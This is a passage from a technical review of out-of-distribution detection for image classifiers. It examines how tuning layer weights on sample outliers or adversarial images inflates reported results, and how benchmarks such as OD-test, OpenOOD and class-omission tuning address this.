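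The real outliers also give weaker evidence for using separate detectors than the artificial marks do. On the ResNet, the deepest branch was best for pacemakers and the third branch was best for women's scans. But with Lee and colleagues' pixel change, the third branch's AUROC for women's scans was 72.1%, only slightly above the deepest branch's 71.4%. On VGG-16, the deepest branch was best for both kinds of outlier. One well-chosen branch would have worked almost as well as two on these tasks, though probably not on the grey squares.

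### How often the best layers change

In newer work on three benchmarks, Krumpl and colleagues fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet to one outlier dataset at a time, then tested each set of weights on all the outlier datasets in the same benchmark. The fitting gave more weight to shallow blocks for MIDOG (microscope images of tissue), intermediate blocks for PhaKIR (video of keyhole surgery) and deeper blocks for ImageNet.

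A designer would fit new weights for each network anyway, so these differences between benchmarks matter less than the comparison within ImageNet. SSB-Hard and NINCO both contain new classes that resemble ImageNet's, but the weights fitted to one differed from those fitted to the other. This doesn't prove that the weights transfer badly, because quite different weights can produce nearly the same ranking when layer scores are strongly correlated.

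With weights calibrated on outliers, the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector got an average AUROC of 98.4% on the three medical datasets, the best of any method tested. On ImageNet, it got 54.4%, while the ordinary Mahalanobis score at the penultimate layer got 89.8%. Weights that ignored the earlier blocks would presumably have got close to 89.8%, so the calibrated weights seem to have been poor for the test outliers. Krumpl and colleagues don't isolate the cause, which could also involve the pixel change.

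Other results suggest that the best layers often change only a little from one kind of outlier to another. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that early features matter more for SVHN house numbers and late features more for the new classes in CIFAR-100. Removing the early features lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 91.6% to 89.9% and the average over all outlier sets by only one point.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), the researchers trained a one-class detector on each layer's features and used an outlier dataset to choose the layer with the lowest error. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they chose layer 13 whether they used TinyImageNet, LSUN, iSUN (more photographs of scenes) or other outliers. This is a counterexample, but those three datasets may be too similar to test transfer well. If the images came from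 the ODIN repository, they could also share the resizing noise described earlier, and one layer might be best at detecting that noise in all three.

The best combination of layers may depend more on the training data than on the outliers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, the best combinations changed between in-distribution datasets but were similar within each one. Some researchers avoid the problem by not combining layers. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) used only the penultimate layer's Mahalanobis score because there was no proper way to choose weights for unseen outliers.

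### From one adversarial attack to another

Lee and colleagues tested transfer directly, using four attacks. FGSM changes every pixel once by the same amount, and BIM repeats that step. DeepFool searches for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes, and CW uses optimisation to find a small change that causes a wrong answer. The researchers fitted the logistic regression either to the attack used in the test or only to FGSM. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC, first for weights fitted to the attack used in the test and then for weights fitted to FGSM.

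| Network and training set | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.57% → 98.91% | 91.57% → 78.06% | 95.84% → 93.90% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.90% → 96.38% | 85.26% → 81.95% | 91.77% → 90.96% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 97.15% → 95.39% | 95.73% → 72.20% | 92.15% → 86.73% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.78% → 99.51% | 83.41% → 83.42% | 87.31% → 87.95% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.17% → 98.27% | 77.57% → 75.63% | 87.05% → 86.20% |
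| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.28% → 99.12% | 95.10% → 93.47% | 97.03% → 96.95% |

In 14 of the 18 cases, using weights fitted to FGSM lowered the detector's score by less than two points, which is good evidence that weights can transfer. Lee and colleagues conclude that a detector tuned on FGSM can accurately detect the more complex attacks. That conclusion is fair for BIM and most of the CW results, but too strong for DeepFool, where the detector lost 13.5 points on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and 23.5 on the one trained on SVHN. Lee and colleagues also tuned the size of the pixel change on FGSM, so the weights may not account for the whole loss.

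The size of the attack doesn't explain these failures, since DeepFool made the largest changes and transferred worst. On the ResNet trained on SVHN, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.25 for FGSM, 0.62 for DeepFool and 0.15 for CW. This fits the two-layer example, where the pattern across layers determines whether weights transfer. BIM is so easy to detect that even imperfect weights may be good enough. If an outlier shifts the scores by six standard deviations in total, weights that capture only half of that shift still give an AUROC of 98.3%.

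The choice of layer score also affects how well the weights transfer. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, fitting the weights to FGSM instead of BIM lowered the AUROC on BIM from 96.9% to 55.8% with local intrinsic dimensionality, but by only half a percentage point with the Mahalanobis score.

Lee and colleagues also tested another detector, which used logistic regression to combine the density of nearby training examples with the network's highest class probability. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it detected BIM with an AUROC of 96.8% when fitted to BIM, but 3.1%, much worse than chance, when fitted to FGSM. One possible reason is that FGSM's single step tends to produce low-confidence predictions, while BIM's repeated steps produce wrong predictions with high confidence. A detector fitted to treat low confidence as a sign of an attack would then rate BIM images as more normal than clean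 ones.

### Why no rule is best against every outlier

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for outlier A at a 5% false alarm rate flags every input whose first score exceeds 1.645. Any test that flags different inputs at the same false alarm rate detects fewer A outliers. The best test for B uses only the second score, so no test is best for both. In statistical terms, there is no *uniformly most powerful* test, meaning one that is best against every alternative.

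The next table adds outlier C, which raises both scores by 2.12. The best possible detection rate at 95% is 91% for each of the three outliers.

| Aggregation rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to A | 91% | 5% | 68% |
| Equal weights | 68% | 68% | 91% |
| Maximum | 86% | 86% | 81% |
| Sum of squared scores | 77% | 77% | 77% |

A designer can still prefer one rule to another. The maximum never reaches the best possible rate of 91%, but its lowest detection rate is the highest of the four. The sum of squares has the same detection rate for any shift of this total size, including shifts that lower the scores, which the maximum would miss. Although no test is best in general, the test for A is best when every outlier raises only the first score, even if by different amounts.

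Haroush and colleagues, citing a 1954 paper by the statistician Allan Birnbaum, write that every reasonable detection method is the most powerful one in some setting. They suggest keeping a set of specialised detectors and adding new ones as new kinds of outlier appear. The p-value rules described earlier can combine these detectors while controlling false alarms.

But each added detector makes the others less sensitive. With ten independent detectors and a total false alarm rate of 5%, each must use a threshold of about 2.57 instead of 1.645. The system would then flag about 68% of type A outliers, compared with 91% for the type A detector used alone. It might also still miss any kind of outlier that has no detector.

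### More weight on the final layer for outliers close to the training data

A designer who knows roughly what kind of outlier to expect can use that knowledge without fitting weights to examples. Early layers respond to basic features that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs share, so Haroush and colleagues expected the final layer to be more useful for telling these datasets apart. They tested this with a weighted version of Fisher's rule in their Max-Simes-Fisher detector:

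$$F_w=-2\sum_\ell w_\ell\ln p_\ell,\qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell=1$$

They gave the final layer a fixed weight and split the remaining weight equally among the other layers. The table compares two averages, one over four tests between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the other over the 18 combinations in Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

| Weight on the final layer | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, detection rate | General benchmark, AUROC | General benchmark, detection rate |
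|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.0% | 17.3% | 99.0% | 96.7% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 20.2% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| 0.25 | 75.6% | 23.2% | 98.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 23.1% | 95.7% | 72.2% |
| 0.75 | 75.4% | 22.6% | 92.0% | 58.1% |
| Highest class probability alone | 82.0% | 27.6% | 86.5% | 46.8% |

Increasing the weight from 0.05 to 0.5 raises AUROC on the similar datasets by almost 6 points but lowers the detection rate on the general benchmark by more than 24 points. A weight of 0.25 gives nearly all of the AUROC gain with a much smaller drop in detection rate.

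Part of that drop in detection rate comes from the p-values rather than the choice of layer. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detection rate falls to zero for all three outlier sets at a weight of 0.5. Haroush and colleagues explain that, with so few training images per class, the p-values are too coarse to separate outliers from normal images at this threshold. Without these three cases, the average detection rate still falls from 97.1% to 86.7%.

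Even with the best weight, the detector does worse on the similar datasets than the highest class probability alone. The difference is small on the ResNets but large on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the detector's AUROC is 57.1% with a weight of 0.5, compared with 75.8% for the highest class probability.

Krumpl and colleagues found the same trade-off on another ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 78.5% and the weighted Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 57.2%. With MIDOG's microscope images as outliers, the AUROCs were 71.6% and 91.2%, respectively.

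## How much does tuning on sample outliers inflate reported results?

A reported detection rate is inflated if it is higher than the rate users would get on outliers the designer didn't have. Researchers can inflate a result by tuning and testing a detector on the same outlier dataset, by tuning it on one family of shifts and claiming it works in general, or by comparing it with detectors that had no outliers to tune on. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

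Lee and colleagues got their main results by tuning and testing on different images from the same outlier dataset. Overfitting to individual images has very little effect with so few weights to fit. If five layer scores are Gaussian and the best weights separate outliers from normal inputs by three standard deviations, estimating those weights from 1,000 images of each kind lowers AUROC by at most a few hundredths of a percentage point.

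Tuning on sample outliers gives a detector an advantage because it reveals which dataset the test outliers will come from. Lee and colleagues fitted new settings for every outlier dataset, so their three results for each network come from three different detectors. A user has to choose one detector before knowing which outliers will arrive. Testing a tuned detector on a second outlier dataset doesn't remove this advantage if both datasets share an artifact, such as the resizing noise in the TinyImageNet and LSUN sets from the ODIN repository.

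Tuning only one of two detectors on the test outliers can make the worse one look better. In the earlier two-layer example, a researcher who fits weights to outlier A and tests them on A, then does the same with B, gets an average AUROC of 98.3%. Equal weights get 93.3%, so the fitted weights look five points better. But a user who fits the weights to A and then encounters B gets an AUROC of 50%.

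### The same detector tuned on real and adversarial outliers

The best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who tuned their detector on real outliers and, separately, on adversarial images. They made the adversarial images by applying FGSM to in-distribution images, which a designer can always do. The table gives the detection rate at 95%, first with real tuning outliers and then with adversarial ones.

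| Network and training set | SVHN | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% → 89.6% | 95.0% → 94.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5% → 62.2% | 86.6% → 87.2% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% → 75.8% | 97.1% → 95.5% | 98.9% → 98.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% → 41.9% | 90.9% → 70.3% | 90.9% → 56.6% |

On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector misses 8% of SVHN images when tuned on other SVHN images and 58% when tuned on adversarial images. AUROC changes less, from 98.4% to 84.4%, so reporting only AUROC can make the inflation look smaller.

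Lee and colleagues also tested networks trained on SVHN, where the detection rate never fell by more than 4.3 points. Across all 18 combinations, the average detection rate fell from 94.7% to 86.2%. This 8.5-point drop does not represent individual cases well, because five combinations lost more than 20 points and the other thirteen lost little or nothing.

Readers also have no simple way to correct a published result, because the loss varies widely between tests. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and LSUN as the outliers, the loss was 34 points on the ResNet and zero on the DenseNet. The loss averaged 23 points in the four tests with SVHN outliers and about 5 points in the twelve tests with TinyImageNet and LSUN. Those two sets contain the resizing noise, which might disturb the same layers as an adversarial change does. If so, the loss on properly resized photographs could be larger.

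The comparison measures only how much better it is to tune on real outliers than on FGSM images. FGSM images may be an unusually bad substitute for SVHN, in which case a designer with other outliers would lose less than 50 points. Lee and colleagues don't report results for tuning on one real outlier dataset and testing on another, which would be closer to many users' situation.

### Why the layer weights aren't the only cause

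Lee and colleagues retuned the size of the pixel change along with the weights. *Simple and Effective Out of Distribution Detection via Cosine based Softmax Loss* (2023) warns that detection is very sensitive to this size. Tuning on adversarial images could therefore have produced good weights but a bad size for the pixel change, or the reverse.

The ODIN results show that a detector without layer weights can lose just as much. ODIN has two settings, the size of its pixel change and a temperature that divides the network's outputs before the softmax. Lee and colleagues tuned both in the same two ways. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN's detection rate on SVHN fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, about the same 50-point loss as the Mahalanobis ensemble's. Over the 18 combinations, ODIN lost 11.1 points on average, more than the ensemble.

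The pixel change probably doesn't explain all of the ensemble's loss either. ODIN also uses it, and on the same ResNet ODIN lost 14 points on LSUN while the ensemble lost 34. This is only weak evidence, though, because the two detectors apply the pixel change differently.

In the earlier ablation on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the ensemble detected 91.5% of SVHN outliers without a pixel change and 96.4% with one. If adversarial tuning had only switched off the pixel change and left the weights as good as before, detection would have fallen by about five points, but it fell by 20.6. The rest of the loss must come from worse weights, a harmful pixel change, or both. Refitting the weights with the pixel change switched off in both conditions would separate the two causes.

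### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose a test that never uses the tuning outliers for evaluation. Their procedure, OD-test, needs a source dataset $D_s$ of normal images and a collection of outlier datasets:

1. Train whatever the detector needs on $D_s$, such as an image classifier.
2. Pick one outlier dataset, $D_v$, and fit the detector's remaining settings, including its threshold, to separate held-out images of $D_s$ from $D_v$.
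3. Measure how accurately the detector separates new images of $D_s$ from each of the other outlier datasets, $D_t$.
4. Repeat this for every choice of $D_v$ and average the results.

Write $R(B\mid A)$ for a detector's result on outliers $B$ after tuning on outliers $A$. An ordinary evaluation reports $R(B\mid B)$, while OD-test reports $R(B\mid A)$ with $A\neq B$. With $m$ outlier datasets, the inflation is therefore

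$$\frac1m\sum_B R(B\mid B)\;-\;\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_B\sum_{A\neq B}R(B\mid A)$$

For the fitted weights in the two-layer example, this is 48 points of AUROC.

Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to small photographs, each with seven or eight outlier datasets made up of other images or random noise. This gave 46 source-outlier pairs for the ordinary evaluation and 308 triplets for OD-test. They recommend choosing datasets whose labels don't overlap, because testing on the same classes of outliers used for tuning reveals little about how a detector handles new ones.

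A network trained directly to tell $D_s$ from $D_v$ gives the clearest result. It was almost perfectly accurate on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The average was the same for both network architectures in the study.

Part of this fall may come from the threshold. Suppose normal inputs score 0 on average, the tuning outliers score 6 and the target outliers score 3, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold for the tuning outliers is 3, which gives 99.9% accuracy. The same threshold gives only 75% accuracy on the target outliers because it misses half of them. The AUROC on the target outliers is still 98.3%, and a threshold of 1.5 would give 93% accuracy. Lee and colleagues' detection rates don't have this problem because their threshold depends only on normal images.

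Shafaei and colleagues also found that the ordinary evaluation generally exaggerated accuracy most for the detectors that could adapt most to the tuning outliers, $D_v$. A whole network trained on $D_v$ can use any feature that distinguishes those images, such as background colour or compression, whereas a detector that only adjusts a threshold on the highest class probability can't.

The study didn't test any layer ensembles. Its DeepEnsemble method averages the predictions of five separate networks, and the closest methods it tested are linear classifiers that weight a network's outputs or an image's distances to its nearest neighbours. A handful of layer weights has far less freedom than a whole network, so a fall to 68% would be a bad prediction for the Mahalanobis ensemble. But having few weights doesn't guarantee a small loss. The two-layer example has only two weights, and ODIN lost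 50 points with two settings.

OD-test can also change which detectors look worth using. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but every method's average accuracy on them was only about 60 to 78%. A simple detector based on the distance to the nearest training image beat one based on the highest class probability under both evaluations. Shafaei and colleagues conclude that a designer who has to tune on outliers should choose a varied set and a method unlikely to overfit.

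### Variation within one outlier dataset

A high score on one dataset may not even carry over to altered versions of the same images. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, using detectors that treated CIFAR-10 as normal. One was a Mahalanobis detector whose settings they tuned on validation images from the same outlier dataset as the test. Its AUROC was 99.3% on unaltered SVHN images.

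They then adjusted the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each SVHN image, searching for the version that the detector rated as most normal. The altered images still showed house numbers, so they were still outliers. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 48.4%, the lowest of the eleven detectors that had done well on the original images. CSI's AUROC fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

These are worst cases, and a user would rarely encounter images chosen so carefully to defeat a detector. Yoon and colleagues also didn't test an untuned version of the same detector, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning caused the failure. But it does show that a near-perfect result on SVHN is weak evidence that a detector can recognize house numbers in general as outliers, let alone other kinds of outliers.

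### The Mahalanobis ensemble in OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a benchmark that tests many detectors under the same rules. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced separate outliers for tuning to avoid what it calls overoptimistic results. *COMBOOD* (2026) still describes version 1.5 as the most recent.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the tuning outliers are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test. For networks trained on ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. When a detector has adjustable settings, the software can try each option, keep the one with the best AUROC on the tuning data, and use it for all the test outliers.

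Zhang and colleagues divide the outlier test datasets into "near" ones, which resemble the training data or are hard to detect, and "far" ones. The table gives the average AUROC on near outliers first, then on far outliers.

| Training set | Mahalanobis ensemble | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.4%, 73.9% | 84.2%, 89.7% | 88.0%, 90.7% |
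| CIFAR-100 | 46.3%, 66.0% | 58.7%, 69.4% | 80.3%, 77.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 54.3%, 69.3% | 61.9%, 74.7% | 83.3%, 90.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 49.7%, 67.5% | 55.4%, 74.3% | 76.0%, 85.2% |

In all eight comparisons, the ensemble does worse than the penultimate layer alone, by 10 points on average, and worse than the highest class probability. Its AUROC is slightly below the 50% expected by chance for the near outliers of CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet.

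The difference between these results and those of Lee and colleagues isn't a reliable measure of inflation, because the benchmark uses different networks, includes outliers that resemble the training data, and leaves out the badly resized images. The Gram matrix detector is a useful check because it needs no outliers for tuning. Sastry and Oore reported that it detected 97.6% of SVHN images on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. But in OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 tests, its average AUROC is 58.7% on near outliers and 71.7% on far ones, about the same as the Mahalanobis ensemble. Tuning on outliers can't explain the Gram detector's poor results, so it may not explain most of the ensemble's either.

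Zhang and colleagues explain how they choose settings in general, but not how they set the ensemble's layer weights. The weights might have been tuned on sample outliers and transferred badly, or they might have been fixed from the start. In February 2024, a user on OpenOOD's *Issues* page asked the project to double-check the number of layers in the ensemble's code. This doesn't prove that there is a mistake, but it's another reason to be cautious. The results are good evidence that this version of the ensemble performs badly, but they don't reliably show why.

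OpenOOD's rules don't prevent every advantage from tuning. For CIFAR, the tuning outliers and test outliers come from different classes of the same dataset, TinyImageNet. OD-test is stricter because its tuning and test outliers come from different datasets.

Outlier Exposure, which trains the network itself on outliers, shows how much it can help when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues trained it on ImageNet classes that aren't in TinyImageNet. On a CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC for near outliers was 88.3%, compared with 80.3% for the highest class probability. They attribute the gain to the similarity between the training outliers and the TinyImageNet test images. On far outliers, Outlier Exposure's AUROC was 81.4%, slightly less than the 82.4% of a nearest-neighbour score that used no outliers.

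### When is it reasonable to tune on outliers?

Despite this criticism, Lee and colleagues' detector did outperform two alternatives available in 2018. When they tuned it on adversarial images, it beat both the highest class probability and ODIN, tuned in the same way, in all 18 combinations.

| Detector | Average detection rate, real tuning outliers | Average detection rate, adversarial tuning images |
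|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (nothing to tune) | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| ODIN | 72.0% | 60.9% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 94.7% | 86.2% |

The ensemble's average lead over ODIN is slightly larger with adversarial tuning than with tuning on real outliers. In their introduction, however, Lee and colleagues highlight a case where tuning on real outliers made the lead much larger. For LSUN outliers on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, they report 45.6% for ODIN and 90.9% for the ensemble, compared with 31.6% and 56.6% with adversarial tuning.

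They also claim that their detector does better with adversarial tuning than ODIN does with real outliers. Its detection rate was higher in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all used SVHN as the outliers, and the largest gap was on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where ODIN detected 62.7% and their detector 41.9%.

Tuning on real outliers is legitimate if the designer knows which kinds to expect. A hospital may know that technicians sometimes upload X-rays of the wrong body part, and it can collect examples. A test on new examples of the same mistake then measures how well the detector catches it. The result is misleading only if someone presents it as the detection rate for unfamiliar scans in general.

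But the designer has to be fairly sure which outliers to expect. In the two-layer example, weights fitted to A give a better average AUROC than equal weights only if at least 90% of future outliers are of type A. A small positive weight on the second layer would lower this threshold.

A designer with many examples of the expected outliers should also consider training a classifier to recognise them. The binary classifiers of Shafaei and colleagues were almost perfect on the kind of outlier they had been trained on. In most cases they were trained on far more than 1,000 examples, so a layer ensemble might still do better when examples are scarce. But if a paper assumes that the outliers are known, such a classifier is a more relevant baseline than the highest class probability. *ATS Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Enhancing Out of Distribution Detection Methods* (2024) similarly argues against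 any tuning on outliers, because a designer who knew about them could have taken them into account when training the original network.

### What should a results table disclose?

A results table should name the dataset and classes of the tuning outliers, because the usual terms are ambiguous. Lee and colleagues write that they tuned on a "separate validation set". Zhang and colleagues write that the same work used "test samples", which is inaccurate if it means the images used for testing but fair if it means other images from the same dataset. The phrase "other images from the SVHN dataset" would have been clearer.

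The table should also list every setting the researchers tuned, including the pixel change, the choice of layers and the threshold, even if they used a shared benchmark. According to OpenOOD's instructions, its automatic search for settings is off by default, so two researchers could run the same detector on the same benchmark and report results with different settings.

If a detector learns from outliers, the most informative addition is the full table of $R(B\mid A)$, with one row for each tuning dataset and one column for each test dataset. The diagonal shows the detector's performance when the designer knows the outliers, and the other entries show it when the designer is wrong about them. With three outlier datasets, there are only six off-diagonal entries per network. Computing them requires no new logistic regressions, because researchers can apply each set of weights already fitted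 for the diagonal, with its pixel change, to the other two test sets.

A detector that usually transfers well can still fail badly on one kind of outlier, so the average of those entries isn't enough. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the average loss was 8.5 points and the largest was 50.

A comparison should give all detectors access to the same outliers or put results with different access in separate columns. The next table uses separate columns for results with SVHN outliers on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, combining Lee and colleagues' detection rates with Sastry and Oore's result for the Gram detector.

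| Detector | No tuning outliers | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on SVHN images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 20.3% | | |
| Gram matrices | 81.4% | | |
| ODIN | | 12.2% | 62.7% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | | 41.9% | 91.9% |

The Mahalanobis ensemble is the best choice for a user who has SVHN images to tune on, but without them the Gram detector catches almost twice as many of these outliers. The table doesn't include an untuned version of the ensemble, such as an equally weighted sum.

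Researchers should also report how many versions of a detector they tried on the test outliers. Choosing the best version is a form of tuning, even if the detector learns only from normal data. Haroush and colleagues published the results of all eight versions of Max-Simes-Fisher, so readers can check that choosing among them added little to the reported performance.

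## How can weights be set without the outliers they must detect?

A designer who has no outliers can make substitutes from the training data and fit the layer weights to those. The substitutes don't have to look like real outliers, as long as they raise the layers' scores in the same proportions as real outliers do. If they mainly raise the scores of different layers, making more of them won't correct the weights.

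Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem by supplying real outliers for tuning. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does the same, with classes that don't appear among the test outliers. A designer with no outliers at all has to choose among substitutes such as these:

| Substitute | Shift it imitates | Layers likely to get more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Extreme change in pixel patterns, with no content | Early |
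| Adversarial images | A deliberate attack | Unclear |
| Shuffled pieces of training images | Semantic shift | Late |
| Classes left out of training | Semantic shift close to the training data | Late |

### Noise and adversarial images

Neighbouring pixels differ far more in an image of Gaussian noise than in a photograph, so the early layers' scores should rise sharply. But noise contains no objects, so it is a poor guide to how the network reacts to an unfamiliar object.

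Noise images can still be good enough for tuning a setting whose exact value hardly matters. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) uses them to tune DICE, a detector that ignores the less important connections to the network's outputs. Its one setting is the share of connections to ignore, and noise images lead to a choice of 0.9 on CIFAR-10, close to the best value for real outliers. However, every value tested from 0.1 to 0.9 gives an AUROC of 94.9% there, and only 0.99 does badly, at 84.3%. Performance can depend much more on the choice of layer weights, as the earlier two-layer example showed.

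Adversarial images are the more common substitute for real outliers when fitting layer weights. Lee and colleagues used FGSM images, which lowered the detection rate by an average of 8.5 points compared with using real outliers. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still fits a Mahalanobis ensemble this way, by logistic regression on images with an FGSM change of 0.001. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that adversarial tuning gives more realistic estimates of performance. That is a good reason to use it in a benchmark, but more realistic estimates don't improve the weights.

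Researchers disagree about which layers adversarial images disturb most. Lee and colleagues' DeepFool results favoured early blocks, but other findings differ:

- *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) reports that the deepest layers separate adversarial images best.
- *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found large differences at every depth. Retraining only the early layers on adversarial images made the network much less vulnerable, while retraining only the late layers didn't make it robust.
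- *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found that the disturbance can grow mainly at a few transitions between layers.

These findings could all be correct for the attacks and networks studied. But a designer can't assume that FGSM will show up best at a particular depth, let alone predict the depth at which the next real outlier will appear.

### Shuffled images

Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, cut each training image into a 3×3 grid and shuffle the pieces. This destroys the object but keeps most of the local texture, so it imitates semantic shift. They use the shuffled images to choose a single block of the network, which amounts to giving every other block a weight of zero. For each block, they divide the strength of its activations on the original image by their strength on the shuffled one, then keep the block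 with the highest average ratio. In all six networks they tested, this was the last block or one of the two before it. (*EOOD* (2025) combines similar puzzles with an entropy-based choice.)

The best depth also depends on the score. For the one-class detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, the best layer was always an early one.

Krumpl and colleagues later tested Yu and colleagues' method more widely. Its average AUROC was 93.3% with CIFAR-10 as the training set, but 54.6% on medical images and 36.0% on industrial ones. The poor results may come from the detector's assumption that unfamiliar images activate the network weakly, rather than from the shuffled images. An AUROC below 50% suggests that many industrial outliers activated the network strongly.

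### Leaving classes out of training

A designer can also create outliers by training a copy of the network without some of its classes, since images from the omitted classes are real photographs of things the copy has never learned. The idea is fairly old in open-set recognition, where a classifier must reject unknown classes. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) tests classifiers by leaving out different combinations of classes. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) chooses settings by treating half of the training classes as unknown. *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* (2021) repeats a similar split several times to get more reliable settings.

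Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, apply the idea to detectors added to an already trained network. They first tuned several detectors on different outlier datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark and compared the share of test outliers each detector missed. The detectors' ranking changed with the tuning dataset, so a detector can lead a published comparison partly because the tuning set happened to suit it.

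Their own procedure needs only the data that trained the original network:

1. Choose $M$ classes at random and train a new network on the others.
2. Draw $S$ tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the remaining classes and the omitted ones.
3. Repeat this for $N$ random choices of omitted classes.
4. Find the detector settings $\phi$ with the best average result over all the networks and tuning sets.
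5. Use those settings with the original network, which knows every class.

With AUROC as the measure, step 4 maximises

$$A(\phi\mid M)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}\mathrm{AUROC}(\phi;\,f_i,\,D_{ij})$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th retrained network and $D_{ij}$ is its $j$-th tuning set. The average protects against an unlucky choice of classes. On CIFAR-10, for example, leaving out trucks but keeping cars gives outliers that are unusually hard to detect. Mondal and colleagues search for the best settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next.

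As printed, the algorithm draws the in-distribution tuning images from the same data that trained the new network. The detector could therefore learn to separate the network's training images from other images, as well as known classes from unknown ones. Using held-out images of the remaining classes would avoid this.

### How many classes to leave out

The number of omitted classes, $M$, must be large enough to cover enough kinds of outlier, but small enough that the retrained networks don't differ too much from the original. Mondal and colleagues tried 1 to 5 omitted classes on CIFAR-10, 5 to 40 on CIFAR-100 and 50 to 300 on the full ImageNet. For each $M$, they found the best settings, drew new tuning sets from the same classes, and recomputed the average AUROC. They kept the $M$ with the highest average.

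One weakness of this rule is that each $M$ gives a different detection problem, so a higher AUROC may only mean that the problem is easier. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, the reported results for PLF and ASH (two detectors described below) use 10 omitted classes. Of the four values tried, 10 gave both detectors their lowest average AUROC on real outliers. PLF reached 87.1% with 10 and 88.0% with 30.

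The choice usually makes little difference. The largest effect for a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet was 2.2 points, again for PLF.

The same rule sets the strength of the noise and adversarial images that serve as baselines in the study, so it may choose versions that are too easy to detect. If many settings separate these substitutes almost perfectly, tuning can't identify the best setting, so the baselines could be weaker than they need to be.

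### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors. ReAct, KNN (the nearest-neighbour distance) and ASH (which keeps only the largest activations) have one setting each. VRA has three, which control how it removes small activations, raises medium ones and caps large ones. PLF has seven, which define a more general function made of straight segments. The table gives the average AUROC after tuning on noise, FGSM images or omitted classes.

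| Detector (settings) | CIFAR-100: noise | FGSM | Omitted classes | ImageNet: noise | FGSM | Omitted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| ASH (1) | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| KNN (1) | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% | 71.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| VRA (3) | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| PLF (7) | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% |

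(The networks are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.)

Omitted classes, used as substitute outliers, gave the clearest gains for VRA and PLF, the detectors with the most settings. For these two detectors on CIFAR-100, omitted classes beat noise by 12 to 13 points. They beat FGSM by only 0.9 to 2.2 points in the table, but by 6.7 points for PLF on the 200-class ImageNet. No substitute was consistently best for the detectors with one setting.

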